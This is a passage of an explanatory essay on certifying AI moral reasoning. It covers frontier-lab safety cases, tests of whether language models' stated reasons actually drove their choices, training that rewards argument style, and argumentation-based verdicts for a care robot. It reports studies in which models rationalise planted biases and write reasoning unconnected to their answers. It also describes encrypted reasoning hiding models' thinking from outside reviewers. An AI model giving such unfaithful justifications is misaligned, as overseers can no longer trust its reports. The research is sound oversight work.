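Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

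A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed procedure. The safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave well, confines it and monitors it. Another member of the team then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, each have a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and the company keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start a plan for pausing all affected training.

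This procedure includes explicit counter-arguments and review, two of the responses to confirmation bias. The individual vetoes are valuable because a dissenter has to convince only one reviewer. But the dissenter and the reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model, so the auditors' independence matters a great deal.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases. It also described a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. This is the company's own account, and outsiders would need to see the cases to judge their quality. They have reason to look closely, because in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, find significant limitations in existing work on safety cases for frontier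 AI.

Even a rigorous safety case of this kind would cover only part of PRAISE, mainly the module on risks. It could show that a model is unlikely to escape from its test environment and still not address who benefits from the model, whose work it replaces or whether the people affected had any say.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, OpenAI has since proposed that all developers be required to show adequate safeguards at agreed levels of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the capability level at which this check would apply or what a developer would have to show to pass.

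## Language models: whether the stated argument produced the action

In the designs built on explicit rules, the rules that supply the arguments also select the action, so changing a rule can change what the robot does. A language model produces its moral arguments in the same way as the rest of its text, and those arguments do not necessarily determine its choices. Suppose a care home replaces its robot's software with a language model, which decides to warn a patient who has refused her tablet. The model might choose the warning because that option came first in its instructions, and then write a good argument about harm and autonomy that played no part in the choice.

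A stated reason is faithful if it actually took part in producing the action, whether or not it is a good reason. If a model chose the warning because it was first on the list, saying so would be faithful, even though the reason is a bad one. The paragraphs about harm and autonomy might give excellent reasons that played no part in the choice.

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer, and nearly all can write a justification with the answer or after it. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful because the model has that text available when it produces the answer, though it may make little use of the text.

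### Changing the reason to see whether the action changes

To find out whether an argument was faithful, testers have to change something and see what happens to the action, because reading the argument more carefully cannot settle the question. The table shows four such tests, with invented examples.

| What testers change | Example | Result that suggests the reason was unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
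| An irrelevant cue | Move "warn her" to the top of the list of options | The model switches to warning, and its reasoning never mentions the order |
| The written reasoning | Replace "the missed dose is dangerous" with "the missed dose is harmless" | The model still warns her |
| A fact that the reason cites | Make the tablet a vitamin pill | The model still warns her, although the danger it cited has gone |
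| Activity inside the model | Suppress the features associated with harm | The model still warns her |

The last three tests can mislead when a model has two reasons for an action and either would be enough. Suppose the model would warn a patient either because her health is in danger or because the home's policy requires it. If testers remove the danger, the model still warns her, even though the danger did play a part in the original warning. Testers therefore need many cases.

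Such tests have given discouraging results for some years. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models could rationalise a bias planted by the testers and never mention it, as *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) recounts. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that faithfulness tended to fall as models became more capable. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

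Researchers who look inside a model still need to intervene on it to show what caused its answer. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the most active neurons in a small model as it answered 54 moral prompts, and used automatically generated descriptions to identify those related to ethics, which made up about 5% of the neurons recorded. The most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third by activity in trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and ninth in the other prompts. Dasdan and colleagues warn against inferring that a highly ranked neuron influenced the verdict, or that ethics played a small role because the share was small. They leave causal influence to studies that alter the neurons' activity.

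Most of the recent work on moral arguments uses less direct evidence. Researchers compare a model's stated reasons with its choices, or question the model about those reasons, and look for signs that the reasons and choices are unconnected.

### Reasons and choices that do not match

Kasat and colleagues assessed models' moral language using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. The stages run from avoiding punishment (stage 1), through meeting social expectations and obeying rules (stages 3 and 4), to applying abstract principles (stages 5 and 6). The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Each model answered every dilemma directly, after step-by-step reasoning, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned a stage to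 each of more than 600 responses.

| Stage | Language models' responses | Typical human figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Model size made little difference. The models' average stages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00, and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Prompt style made no statistically significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without developing the reasoning itself.

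The distribution alone only weakly supports that conclusion. Developers train models to produce answers that people judge ethically appropriate, and such answers tend to mention rights and universal principles, so models would be expected to score highly whether or not those principles affect their choices. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the scale and the training may favour the same kind of answer. Two stage 5 answers can also appeal to different principles and recommend different actions, so similar scores across dilemmas do not show that models ignore the differences between the dilemmas, though Kasat and colleagues treat them as a sign of this.

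Their finding about actions is more relevant to faithfulness. Across all the models, the stage of the reasoning was strongly associated with the stage of the chosen action. But some models gave stage 5 or 6 arguments and chose actions that better fitted stage 3 or 4. This gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen model, both of which had extra training in reasoning.

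A real mismatch would show that the stated argument did not fully explain the choice. It is unclear how many of these mismatches are real, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, not actions. Someone can refuse to steal the drug for fear of prison or out of respect for the chemist's rights, so the refusal itself does not belong to a stage. In addition, language models made the classifications, and the researchers leave checking them against human annotators to future work.

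Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, avoid this difficulty by comparing each model's advice with values that it had stated for the same situation. They assembled 4,941 requests for advice and used ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, benevolence and self-direction. Each model did three things:

- It stated, for each value, whether advice to this person should encourage it, discourage it or stay neutral.
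- It replied to the person directly.
- It wrote four steps of reasoning and then replied.

Two other models identified the values in each reply and judged whether the reply encouraged them. Their labels agreed reasonably well with human labels on 240 examples (a kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The scores below measure how well the replies matched the stated values in 500 of the situations, where 1 is a perfect match.

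| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Three of the four models matched their stated values less closely when they reasoned first. The differences are small, and the paper gives GPT-4o's score after reasoning as 0.415 in this comparison, 0.422 for the full set of situations and 0.432 in a later experiment on a 500-situation sample. The low scores also overstate the conflict between the values a model endorses and its replies. The scoring counts a value that the reply never mentions as neutral, so a model that endorses five values and writes a short reply about two of them gets a poor score without contradicting itself.

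Rakshit and colleagues also tracked which values appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its reply. The model often dropped power, achievement and stimulation, and usually kept security and universalism. They call this suppression and suggest that training for socially acceptable answers may cause it, but some of it could be ordinary deliberation. A person who considers their career prospects and decides that a sick parent matters more has not reasoned unfaithfully, even if they never mention the career again.

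Their most informative result comes from trying to correct GPT-4o's output. One program compared the model's reasoning with its stated values, rewrote the reasoning where they differed, and had the model reply again. Another left the reasoning unchanged and rewrote the reply.

| What the program repaired | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning | 0.432 | 0.431 | 0.444 |
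| The reply | 0.451 | 0.539 | 0.577 |

Repairing the reasoning is similar to the test in which researchers edit a model's reasoning and see how its answer changes. On average, the repair hardly affected how well the replies matched the stated values, which suggests that the reasoning only weakly influenced the replies. Human judges did notice some improvement. When they had a preference, they chose the new replies in 57% to 60% of comparisons, compared with 65% to 68% when the program rewrote the replies themselves. The automatic scores may overstate the benefit of both repairs, because the same method of detecting values guided the rewriting and measured the result.

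Rewriting a language model's reply is similar to enforcing rules on a robot at runtime. It can make the advice fit the stated values, but the chain of thought before the original reply does not explain the rewritten one, so an audit trail would need to include the rewriting.

### Defending an argument under questioning

Henselmans and colleagues examine whether a model can defend its argument, whatever its verdict. They draw on Julia Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (producing appropriate answers) and moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). They suggest that a model that only imitates moral reasoning should do badly when someone challenges individual steps in its argument.

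The test uses 200 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, and has four phases:

1. The model reasons, gives a verdict and justifies it.
2. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies which argumentation scheme the reasoning uses and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. It does the same for the justification.
3. The model answers both sets of questions.
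4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the answers. They check whether the claims are reasonable to believe, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion. They also score each defence as a whole.

A defence fails if it gets the lowest mark on any of these criteria.

| Model | Defences that failed | Dilemmas with the same scheme in reasoning and justification |
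|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | reasoning encrypted |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 62.5% |

Most models produced good defences. Nearly all the failures were due to insufficient grounds, and very few to irrelevant or unreasonable claims. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps", about 13 per thousand words compared with 9. The models rarely contradicted themselves, and more often weakened a claim after someone questioned it.

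It is hard to know whether this weakening is a fault. If a judge asks whether the patient understood the warning, "perhaps she did not" may be the right answer. Henselmans and colleagues accept that their scoring cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. A model that never conceded could therefore score better than one that made justified concessions.

The two judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people resolved the rest. Only 18.2% of the defences failed, so by a rough calculation even two judges who flagged failures at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time. Each judge also marked defences from its own model, although GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences about as often as Claude did. Llama's result is partly an artefact, because it often did not follow the required answer format and the program then treated its whole answer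 as reasoning.

Comparing argument schemes tests faithfulness more directly. In at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model with readable reasoning reached its verdict with one type of argument and justified it with another. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but about 16% of the justifications, so a reviewer who saw only the justifications would overestimate how often the models had relied on them. Some of these differences may come from the single judge that classified the arguments, because a text can fit more than one scheme.

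The models also defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by 0.002 to 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. But they could see both texts when they defended their reasoning, which gave them an advantage in that part of the test.

Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the results count against the strong hypothesis that models' moral arguments fail as soon as someone challenges them. That seems right, but it does not show that the arguments are faithful. A model that can compose a plausible argument after choosing can probably also compose plausible answers to questions about it, as a barrister can defend a client's decision without having helped make it.

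### Rewarding a model for arguing well

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether developers can improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding it for arguing well, which could work if good arguments led to good judgments. They ran the test at Google DeepMind with a small version of the company's Gemma-4 model.

They first used a larger Gemma model to find dilemmas in four nineteenth-century novels and write each one in logical form, with a premise *P* about the situation and two duties, *D*₁ and *D*₂. A logic program then made three checks:

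- *P* and *D*₁ can both hold.
- *P* and *D*₂ can both hold.
- *P*, *D*₁ and *D*₂ cannot all hold.

Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. These checks exclude dilemmas with an easy compromise as long as the logical form matches the story, but the researchers acknowledge that the program checks only the logical form. If the larger model had encoded the care robot's choice as "notify" and "do not notify", the dilemma would have passed even if the robot could have resolved it by asking the patient why she refused.

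They combined each dilemma with five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and care ethics, to make 780 prompts. For each prompt, training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote eight answers that argued from the assigned theory.
2. The same model compared the answers in pairs and judged which was better argued. It judged all 28 pairs in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie.
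3. A program turned the wins, losses and ties into a strength *s* for each answer.
4. It adjusted the strengths to penalise answers that were longer than the others in the group.
5. It subtracted the average reward of the other seven answers from each answer's own reward. Training then made the answers with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

The strengths come from a statistical model in which answer *i* beats answer *j* with probability

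e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*ᵢ) + ν e^(*s*ⱼ))

where ν is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. If ν were 2, for example, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time.

The judge assesses logic, rhetoric and how well an answer deals with opposing views, and nothing in the procedure rewards a correct verdict. The experiment therefore depends on whether better arguments lead to better judgment.

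The judge was fairly good at recognising arguments that people like. The researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments written and rated by humans. Before training, it had a stable preference in about two-thirds of the pairs, and 78.5% of those preferences matched the human ratings. A much larger Gemma model reached a stable preference far more often, and 80.4% of its stable preferences matched.

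The researchers then tested the trained model on three benchmarks they had not used to train it. They used 680 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, each with two options, and 1,391 everyday requests for advice from ELEPHANT. ELEPHANT also measures moral sycophancy, which here means siding with whichever party to a conflict tells the story. In MORABLES, the model chooses the moral of a fable from five possible answers. The benchmark uses 709 fables and altered versions of them.

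| Measure | Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | MoralChoice | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | ELEPHANT | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy | ELEPHANT | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | ELEPHANT | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the right moral | MORABLES | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more direct, but its judgment did not improve. It still sided with the narrator almost as often as before, and it accepted more of users' assumptions. It also got slightly worse at the fables, the only one of these tests with an answer key.

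Consistency under reordering is a weak test of judgment because a model can pass it without considering the dilemma. A care robot that always issued a warning would give the same verdict when the options swapped places, whatever was wrong with the patient. The new consistency was also limited to the role that training had rewarded. When the trained model went back to judging pairs of human arguments, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

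The clearest change between the model's first and second passes through the dilemmas was in its writing style. It used "must" and "should" much more, and "because", "though" and "even if" less. The reward favoured words of obligation more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. The same change appeared under all five ethical theories, so the model had learned a way of writing rather than a moral doctrine. A reviewer might easily mistake this style for better reasoning, although the second-pass answers gave fewer explicit reasons and concessions.

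De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest one explanation for both the firmness and the pliability. A model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs premises, and the easiest to find are in the user's message. If a daughter writes that her mother is "being stubborn about her tablets again", a decisive model may accept the stubbornness as fact and advise the daughter on overcoming it. They have not yet tested whether models accept framing more readily as they become more decisive during training.

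Results from the untrained model fit this explanation. When the researchers put four carefully chosen example answers in its prompt, its verdicts changed with the order of the options in 2.1% of cases, fewer than after training. Moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of requests, and it classified 32 of 587 easy dilemmas as impossible to resolve, up from 5.

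Two other versions of the training produced models that were about as consistent as the main version's but somewhat more sycophantic. One version used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, and the other also applied the training signal to the model's private reasoning. The literary source therefore seems to matter less than the reward.

The findings come from one small model and a single run of each version, so another run might give different figures. No human rated the trained model's arguments. Language models scored indirectness and the acceptance of framing, and although the larger Gemma model's scores showed both changes going in the same direction, the two judges often disagreed about individual replies. The results on reordering, sycophancy and fables are more reliable because they need no judge. They show that a developer can make a model more consistent without improving its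 moral judgment. A larger model, or an independent judge, might gain more from the same kind of training.

### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

The main version of this training applied the reward only to the visible answers, not to the model's private reasoning. Researchers have good reason to do this, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write reasoning for show, and reviewers could then no longer use it to detect problems.

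However, when training left the reasoning alone, the reasoning shrank from an average of 392 words to 265, while the answers grew from 780 to 1,078. The word overlap between the two fell by 35%, whereas it rose by 4% in the version that trained both. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues note that shared words do not measure faithfulness, since a model can paraphrase its real reasons or copy irrelevant ones. They still see a risk that leaving the reasoning alone will separate a model's stated justification from its verdict.

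Outsiders cannot make even this simple comparison for many commercial models. GPT-5.4 had the best scores in the study by Henselmans and colleagues, but they received its reasoning in encrypted form and could score only its justifications. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether those justifications matched the reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers received summaries of the reasoning, and earlier research had found that such summaries can misrepresent the original.

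Henselmans and colleagues argue that encrypting a model's reasoning removes an opportunity for oversight, because outsiders cannot check it for warning signs. An assurance case that relies on people reading a model's chain of thought would therefore have to show that they see the reasoning itself, not a summary, and that the reasoning affects what the model does.

### Letting the arguments compute the verdict

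Another approach uses an argumentative language model, in which the model writes and scores arguments for and against a claim, but a fixed formula calculates the verdict. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that does this for yes-or-no questions. Users can change a score or add an argument, and the application recalculates the answer.

The arguments form a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. It extends Dung's frameworks with a relation of support as well as attack, and with a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument's initial strength. A common formula, called DF-QuAD, first combines the strengths of all the arguments that attack a claim:

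*v*ₐ = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ)

It combines the supporting arguments in the same way to give *v*ₛ. If the claim's base score is *v*₀, its final strength is

- *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ) if the support is stronger;
- *v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ) if the attack is stronger;
- *v*₀ if they are equal.

Suppose a model has to assess the claim that the care robot should warn the patient, and produces these invented arguments:

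| Argument | Role | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| The robot should warn her | Claim | 0.5 |
| Missing the dose could harm her | Supports the claim | 0.7 |
| A warning gives her time to change her mind | Supports the claim | 0.4 |
| A warning puts pressure on a competent adult | Attacks the claim | 0.6 |

The combined support is 1 − (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.82, and the attack is 0.6. The claim's final strength is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.6) = 0.61. If the robot acts on any claim above 0.5, it warns her.

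This explanation is faithful in a way that a chain of thought is not, because the verdict comes from these arguments and scores and from nothing else. A reviewer can repeat the calculation and work out how the verdict would respond to any change:

| Change | Support | Attack | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| The model scores the argument about pressure at 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
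| The model states the argument about pressure twice, in different words | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| A nurse adds, with a score of 0.8, that yesterday's tablet made her vomit, which attacks the argument about harm | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In the last three rows, the robot does not warn her. The nurse's addition is a good reason for a different verdict and shows the value of letting people contest the arguments. The model's repetition adds nothing new and should not change the verdict, but the formula counts every argument separately, so someone has to check for duplicates. The original argumentative language models allowed only one supporter and one attacker for each argument, which avoids this problem but also excludes genuine second reasons.

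The remaining row shows the main weakness. The verdict depends on whether the pressure on the patient is scored 0.6 or 0.9, and the language model supplies that score. Any reason the model gives for the number may not be what produced it. The model might even give every objection a low score because of a hidden bias towards warning, and the formula would then correctly calculate a verdict from biased scores.

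*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) extends the approach to choices among several options. Its system, ArgEval, reads policy documents in advance and builds a general framework for each option, with conditions that state when each argument applies. For each case, a language model extracts the relevant facts, a program removes the arguments whose conditions those facts do not meet, and the formula scores the remaining arguments. If a user corrects an argument in a general framework, the change also affects later cases, even if it is mistaken. In one trial, a correction prompted by a single case substantially improved the system's performance.

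The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The system used four clinical guidelines to assess nine treatments for 360 invented patients. They compared its scores with labels from rules that an oncologist had helped write and had reviewed. The best version matched 88.2% of the labels, while the same language model without argumentation matched 86.3%. But ArgEval's results depended heavily on its settings, and the worst of its 16 versions matched only 44.3%. Adding a list of critical questions improved some versions and made others worse.

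The matching rule is also very lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If the end points count, a system that scored every treatment 0.5 would match every label without distinguishing between treatments. This may have helped the versions of ArgEval that gave each treatment a base score of 0.5, because a treatment with no applicable arguments keeps its base score. Those versions did better in all eight comparisons with versions in which the model chose the base score. Dejl and colleagues offer another explanation, that a treatment with a high initial score may still be wrong for a particular patient. They also measured how well each system ranked the treatments, where a constant score would not help in the same way. The versions with the fixed base score did better on that measure in six of the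 eight comparisons.

This is encouraging evidence that a language model can turn guidelines into a usable framework, but the test did not involve moral disagreement. An oncologist can check a treatment's score against clinical evidence, whereas no similar evidence exists for how strongly pressure on a patient counts against warning her. Testers could at least check whether irrelevant changes affect the scores. If the argument about pressure gets a 0.6 when the model reads it first and a 0.9 when it reads it last, a reviewer should not rely on either number.

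## From a sound record to a right action

Suppose a certifier holds a full record of the care robot's decision to warn its patient. It contains the perceptions, the scores, the clauses and all ten arguments, and the argument for warning belongs to the only extension. It is tempting to conclude that warning her was right. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The record is complete and faithful.
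2. Its factual inputs are true.
3. It represents every morally relevant consideration.
4. The priorities among those considerations are right.
5. The acceptance rule carries rightness from premises to conclusion. In other words, if premises 1 to 4 hold and the rule accepts the argument for an action, the action is right.

The argument is valid only because premise 5 is strong enough to make it so. A certifier who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and whose doubts are independent, should be about 59% sure that all five hold. If no two premises could fail together, the figure drops to 50%. The action may be right even if a premise is false, so these figures measure only the support the record provides.

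### A right action for a bad reason

The evidence for premise 1 is mostly technical. Engineers can protect the log against tampering, check that it lists every input the software reads, and rerun the decision from the stored inputs to see whether it produces the same action. For a language model, they also have to intervene on the reasoning, because the stated reasons may not have influenced the choice.

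The conclusion may not need this premise. Suppose the home's managers had secretly ranked avoiding complaints above every other value, and the robot warned the patient because her son complains a lot. The record, however, contains a different argument, about the danger of a missed dose, which somebody added because it looked better. If the dose mattered and a warning was the gentlest way to protect her, warning her was right, whatever the robot's reason. A certifier who trusted the record would still judge the action correctly, despite being wrong about why the robot did it.

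The problem arises when the next patient, who never has visitors, refuses the same drug. Nobody will complain, so the robot leaves her alone. The objection is therefore sound for a single completed action, but a certificate covers future patients, and only the reasons that actually drive the robot indicate how it will treat them. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) gives another reason for wanting faithful explanations. People ask for explanations so that they can challenge a decision or demand an apology, and an explanation unconnected with how the machine decided would be a "just-so" story.

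Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study human-robot interaction, made a related case in 2016 against moral Turing tests, which judge a machine by whether its moral answers match a person's. They object that a machine could pass such a test by deception or with inadequate reasoning, and that a machine capable of behaving better than people would have no reason to do so. They would rely instead on verification, by which they mean designing a system whose reasoning is transparent, accountable and a reliable guide to how it will perform.

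They seem right that matching answers are poor evidence about reasoning. Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists the same questions as their program to look for expert agreement, not a convincing imitation, but they too compared only answers. However, verification needs a standard to check against. An engineer can verify that the robot gives harm prevention near-absolute priority, but somebody still has to judge whether it should. We shouldn't give up comparing its answers with those of thoughtful people altogether, because this is one of the few sources of evidence on that question.

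A model's ability to defend an answer doesn't reliably predict its future behaviour either. Henselmans and colleagues report that the language models that handled critical questions well failed tests of coherence when they had to reach moral verdicts as agents. A model that defends tonight's warning very well may therefore take the opposite view tomorrow.

### Reasonable mistakes

Testers can support premise 2 by comparing the robot's perceptions with a second sensor, a blood test or a nurse's notes. As Cave and colleagues point out, good reasoning does not make up for errors in those perceptions.

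But the premise may be too demanding. Suppose the pharmacy mislabelled the tablets, and every check available to the robot indicated that they were the right drug. Its warning then pressured the patient to take something harmful. Most people would not blame a nurse who did the same. Philosophers call an action subjectively right if it is right given the agent's evidence, and objectively right if it is right given the facts. For its action to be subjectively right, the robot needs only good grounds for its inputs.

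A certifier can reasonably settle for this weaker premise, as Dennis and colleagues did when they proved that their aircraft chooses the best landing place it believes to be available. But the certificate should then claim only subjective rightness. A family whose mother took the wrong drug will want to know whether the home had promised that the system would do the right thing, or only what was right given its beliefs.

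Some inputs are also predictions. Warning scores 1 for preventing harm because somebody expected patients to respond to it, and no sensor can confirm that in advance. Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argues that machine ethics can make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the computational limits of the agents and the complexity of the world. The last two limit prediction. A robot that faced thirty yes-or-no choices in one night would have over a billion combinations to compare. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) formally classifies the problems that moral theories pose by the resources, such as time and memory, that a computer would need to solve them.

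Nurses don't work through a billion combinations either. For a robot with six possible actions, testers can count how often patients take their tablets after a warning, and the results support the prediction for similar patients. Cave and colleagues answer such worries more broadly. They say that most people who build these machines would presumably agree that moral reasoning guarantees nothing, and claim only that it can improve a machine's decisions. This is a fair defence of the research, but if moral reasoning guarantees nothing, a certifier cannot infer that an action is right merely because the machine reasoned about ethics.

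### A consideration nobody encoded

Critical questions, hazard analysis, interviews with patients and records of complaints can all reveal that something is missing from the robot's inputs. GenEth can too, when ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with the same scores. But these methods find omissions one at a time, and none of them can establish that no omissions remain, which premise 3 requires.

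Some philosophers think morality is uncodifiable, meaning that no list of rules can capture everything a morally sensitive person would notice. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, concludes that artificial moral agents are unlikely to have full moral competence but may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity matters less. Such areas might include keeping a fair waiting list for physiotherapy, but probably not responding to a frightened woman who won't take her tablet.

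Sparrow (2021) goes further in *Why machines cannot be moral*, arguing that moral dilemmas are problems for particular people, and not just for everyone who faces a similar situation. A daughter who has promised never to nag her mother and a nurse on a night shift might meet the same refusal and rightly respond in different ways. If so, giving the robot more facts about the situation would not solve the problem, because the right response depends partly on who is responding.

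A care home could answer that it often needs decisions that do not depend on who is on duty, and that it is asking only whether it may give this task to a machine. That answer works better for waiting lists than for refusals, where a patient's relationship with her carer may be something the home ought to protect.

Anderson and Anderson are more optimistic. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they reply to critics who worry about unpredictable behaviour in novel situations. They write that a learned principle governs everything their machines do and, ideally, can ensure ethical behaviour even in situations nobody anticipated. They say they have observed this in their projects, and add that humans have a worse record.

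Whether this meets the objection depends on what is new about the situation. When familiar duties combine in an unfamiliar way, the principle's clauses still apply and may well give a sensible answer. But the principle cannot take into account a consideration that has no input, such as yesterday's vomiting. The robot also compares less favourably with people in this case, because a nurse who hears about the vomiting can consider it at once, without waiting for an engineer.

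Certifiers could weaken premise 3 to the claim that no omitted consideration would have changed the result. This is easier to support, because many omissions don't matter, and a program can work out how fragile the result is. The care robot's result is very fragile, because all four accepted arguments assume that the consequences of warning are acceptable. A single unanswered objection to that assumption would defeat them all.

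We can also use the table of ten arguments to calculate what would happen next. Suppose a nurse enters the vomiting as an objection to warning the patient. One of the arguments this objection defeats is the only one that counted against notifying the overseer. Notifying therefore survives, defeats charging and waiting, and becomes the robot's justified action, so the robot would carry out the threat that the nurse objected to. If the nurse also enters the vomiting as an objection to notifying, neither warning nor notifying is justified, and the robot goes back to its waiting position.

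The patient might need an overseer who knows about the vomiting, or she might want everyone to leave her alone until morning. Someone has to make a moral judgment about which actions the vomiting counts against, because the fact alone does not settle it.

### A cruel order, applied without error

If a malicious engineer reverses the sign of every score for preventing harm, the robot treats leaving its patient in danger as a duty fulfilled. The published clauses then rank waiting above all five alternatives. The robot returns to its waiting position without warning anyone, and the argument for doing so is sceptically justified because nothing attacks it. A proof that the robot applies its clauses correctly would still hold. The inference fails at premise 4, and no check on the derivation could reveal this.

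Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that building ethical robots has an inherent limitation. Cave and colleagues cite them for the worry that a machine's capacity for moral reasoning may be especially vulnerable to corruption. Access controls and a comparison with the approved scores would catch the malicious engineer, but would not help if the people who approved the scores were cruel or had grown used to treating patients badly.

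Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss what would make a value order acceptable. They report one suggestion, that an agent should not rank its own lesser values above other people's more important ones. This rules out an ant that prefers its own pleasure to the grasshopper's life. It doesn't help with a choice between the patient's health and her autonomy, since both values are hers, and somebody still has to say which values are more important.

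They also propose deriving value orders from a society's court decisions and its stories. Judges often have to choose between values, and fables exist to teach such choices. This would make the order less dependent on one designer's opinions. However, Bench-Capon and Modgil use a single model for both the fable of the ant, which teaches that the improvident should go hungry, and the parable of the Prodigal Son, whose father welcomes him home and feeds him. A machine that learned from both would need some way to decide which lesson applied. (They suggest that repentance makes a difference, and that compassion is easier to defend the first time than the tenth.)

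Court decisions have a similar problem. Bench-Capon and Modgil quote Justice Marshall's remark in a 1972 US Supreme Court case that precedent sometimes gives way "to changing values". So the order that best fits past decisions may be one the courts are about to abandon, perhaps because it is cruel.

Philosophers often defend principles by reflective equilibrium, which Porter and colleagues adapted for their justice argument. They start from the moral judgments people already make, look for principles that fit, and revise whichever seems less credible when the two conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people make considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular situations to abstract principles. They reach equilibrium when they no longer feel inclined to revise any of their judgments or principles.

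The care robot's clause u7, which lets a small gain in preventing harm outweigh any loss of autonomy, can illustrate the method. Suppose reviewers feel sure that nobody should put heavy pressure on a competent patient. They could change the clause, and a program could calculate what each change would do on the evening in question:

| Bound for autonomy in u7 | Warning or waiting? | Notifying or waiting? |
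|---|---|---|
| −4, as published | Warning | Notifying |
| −1 | Warning | Tie |
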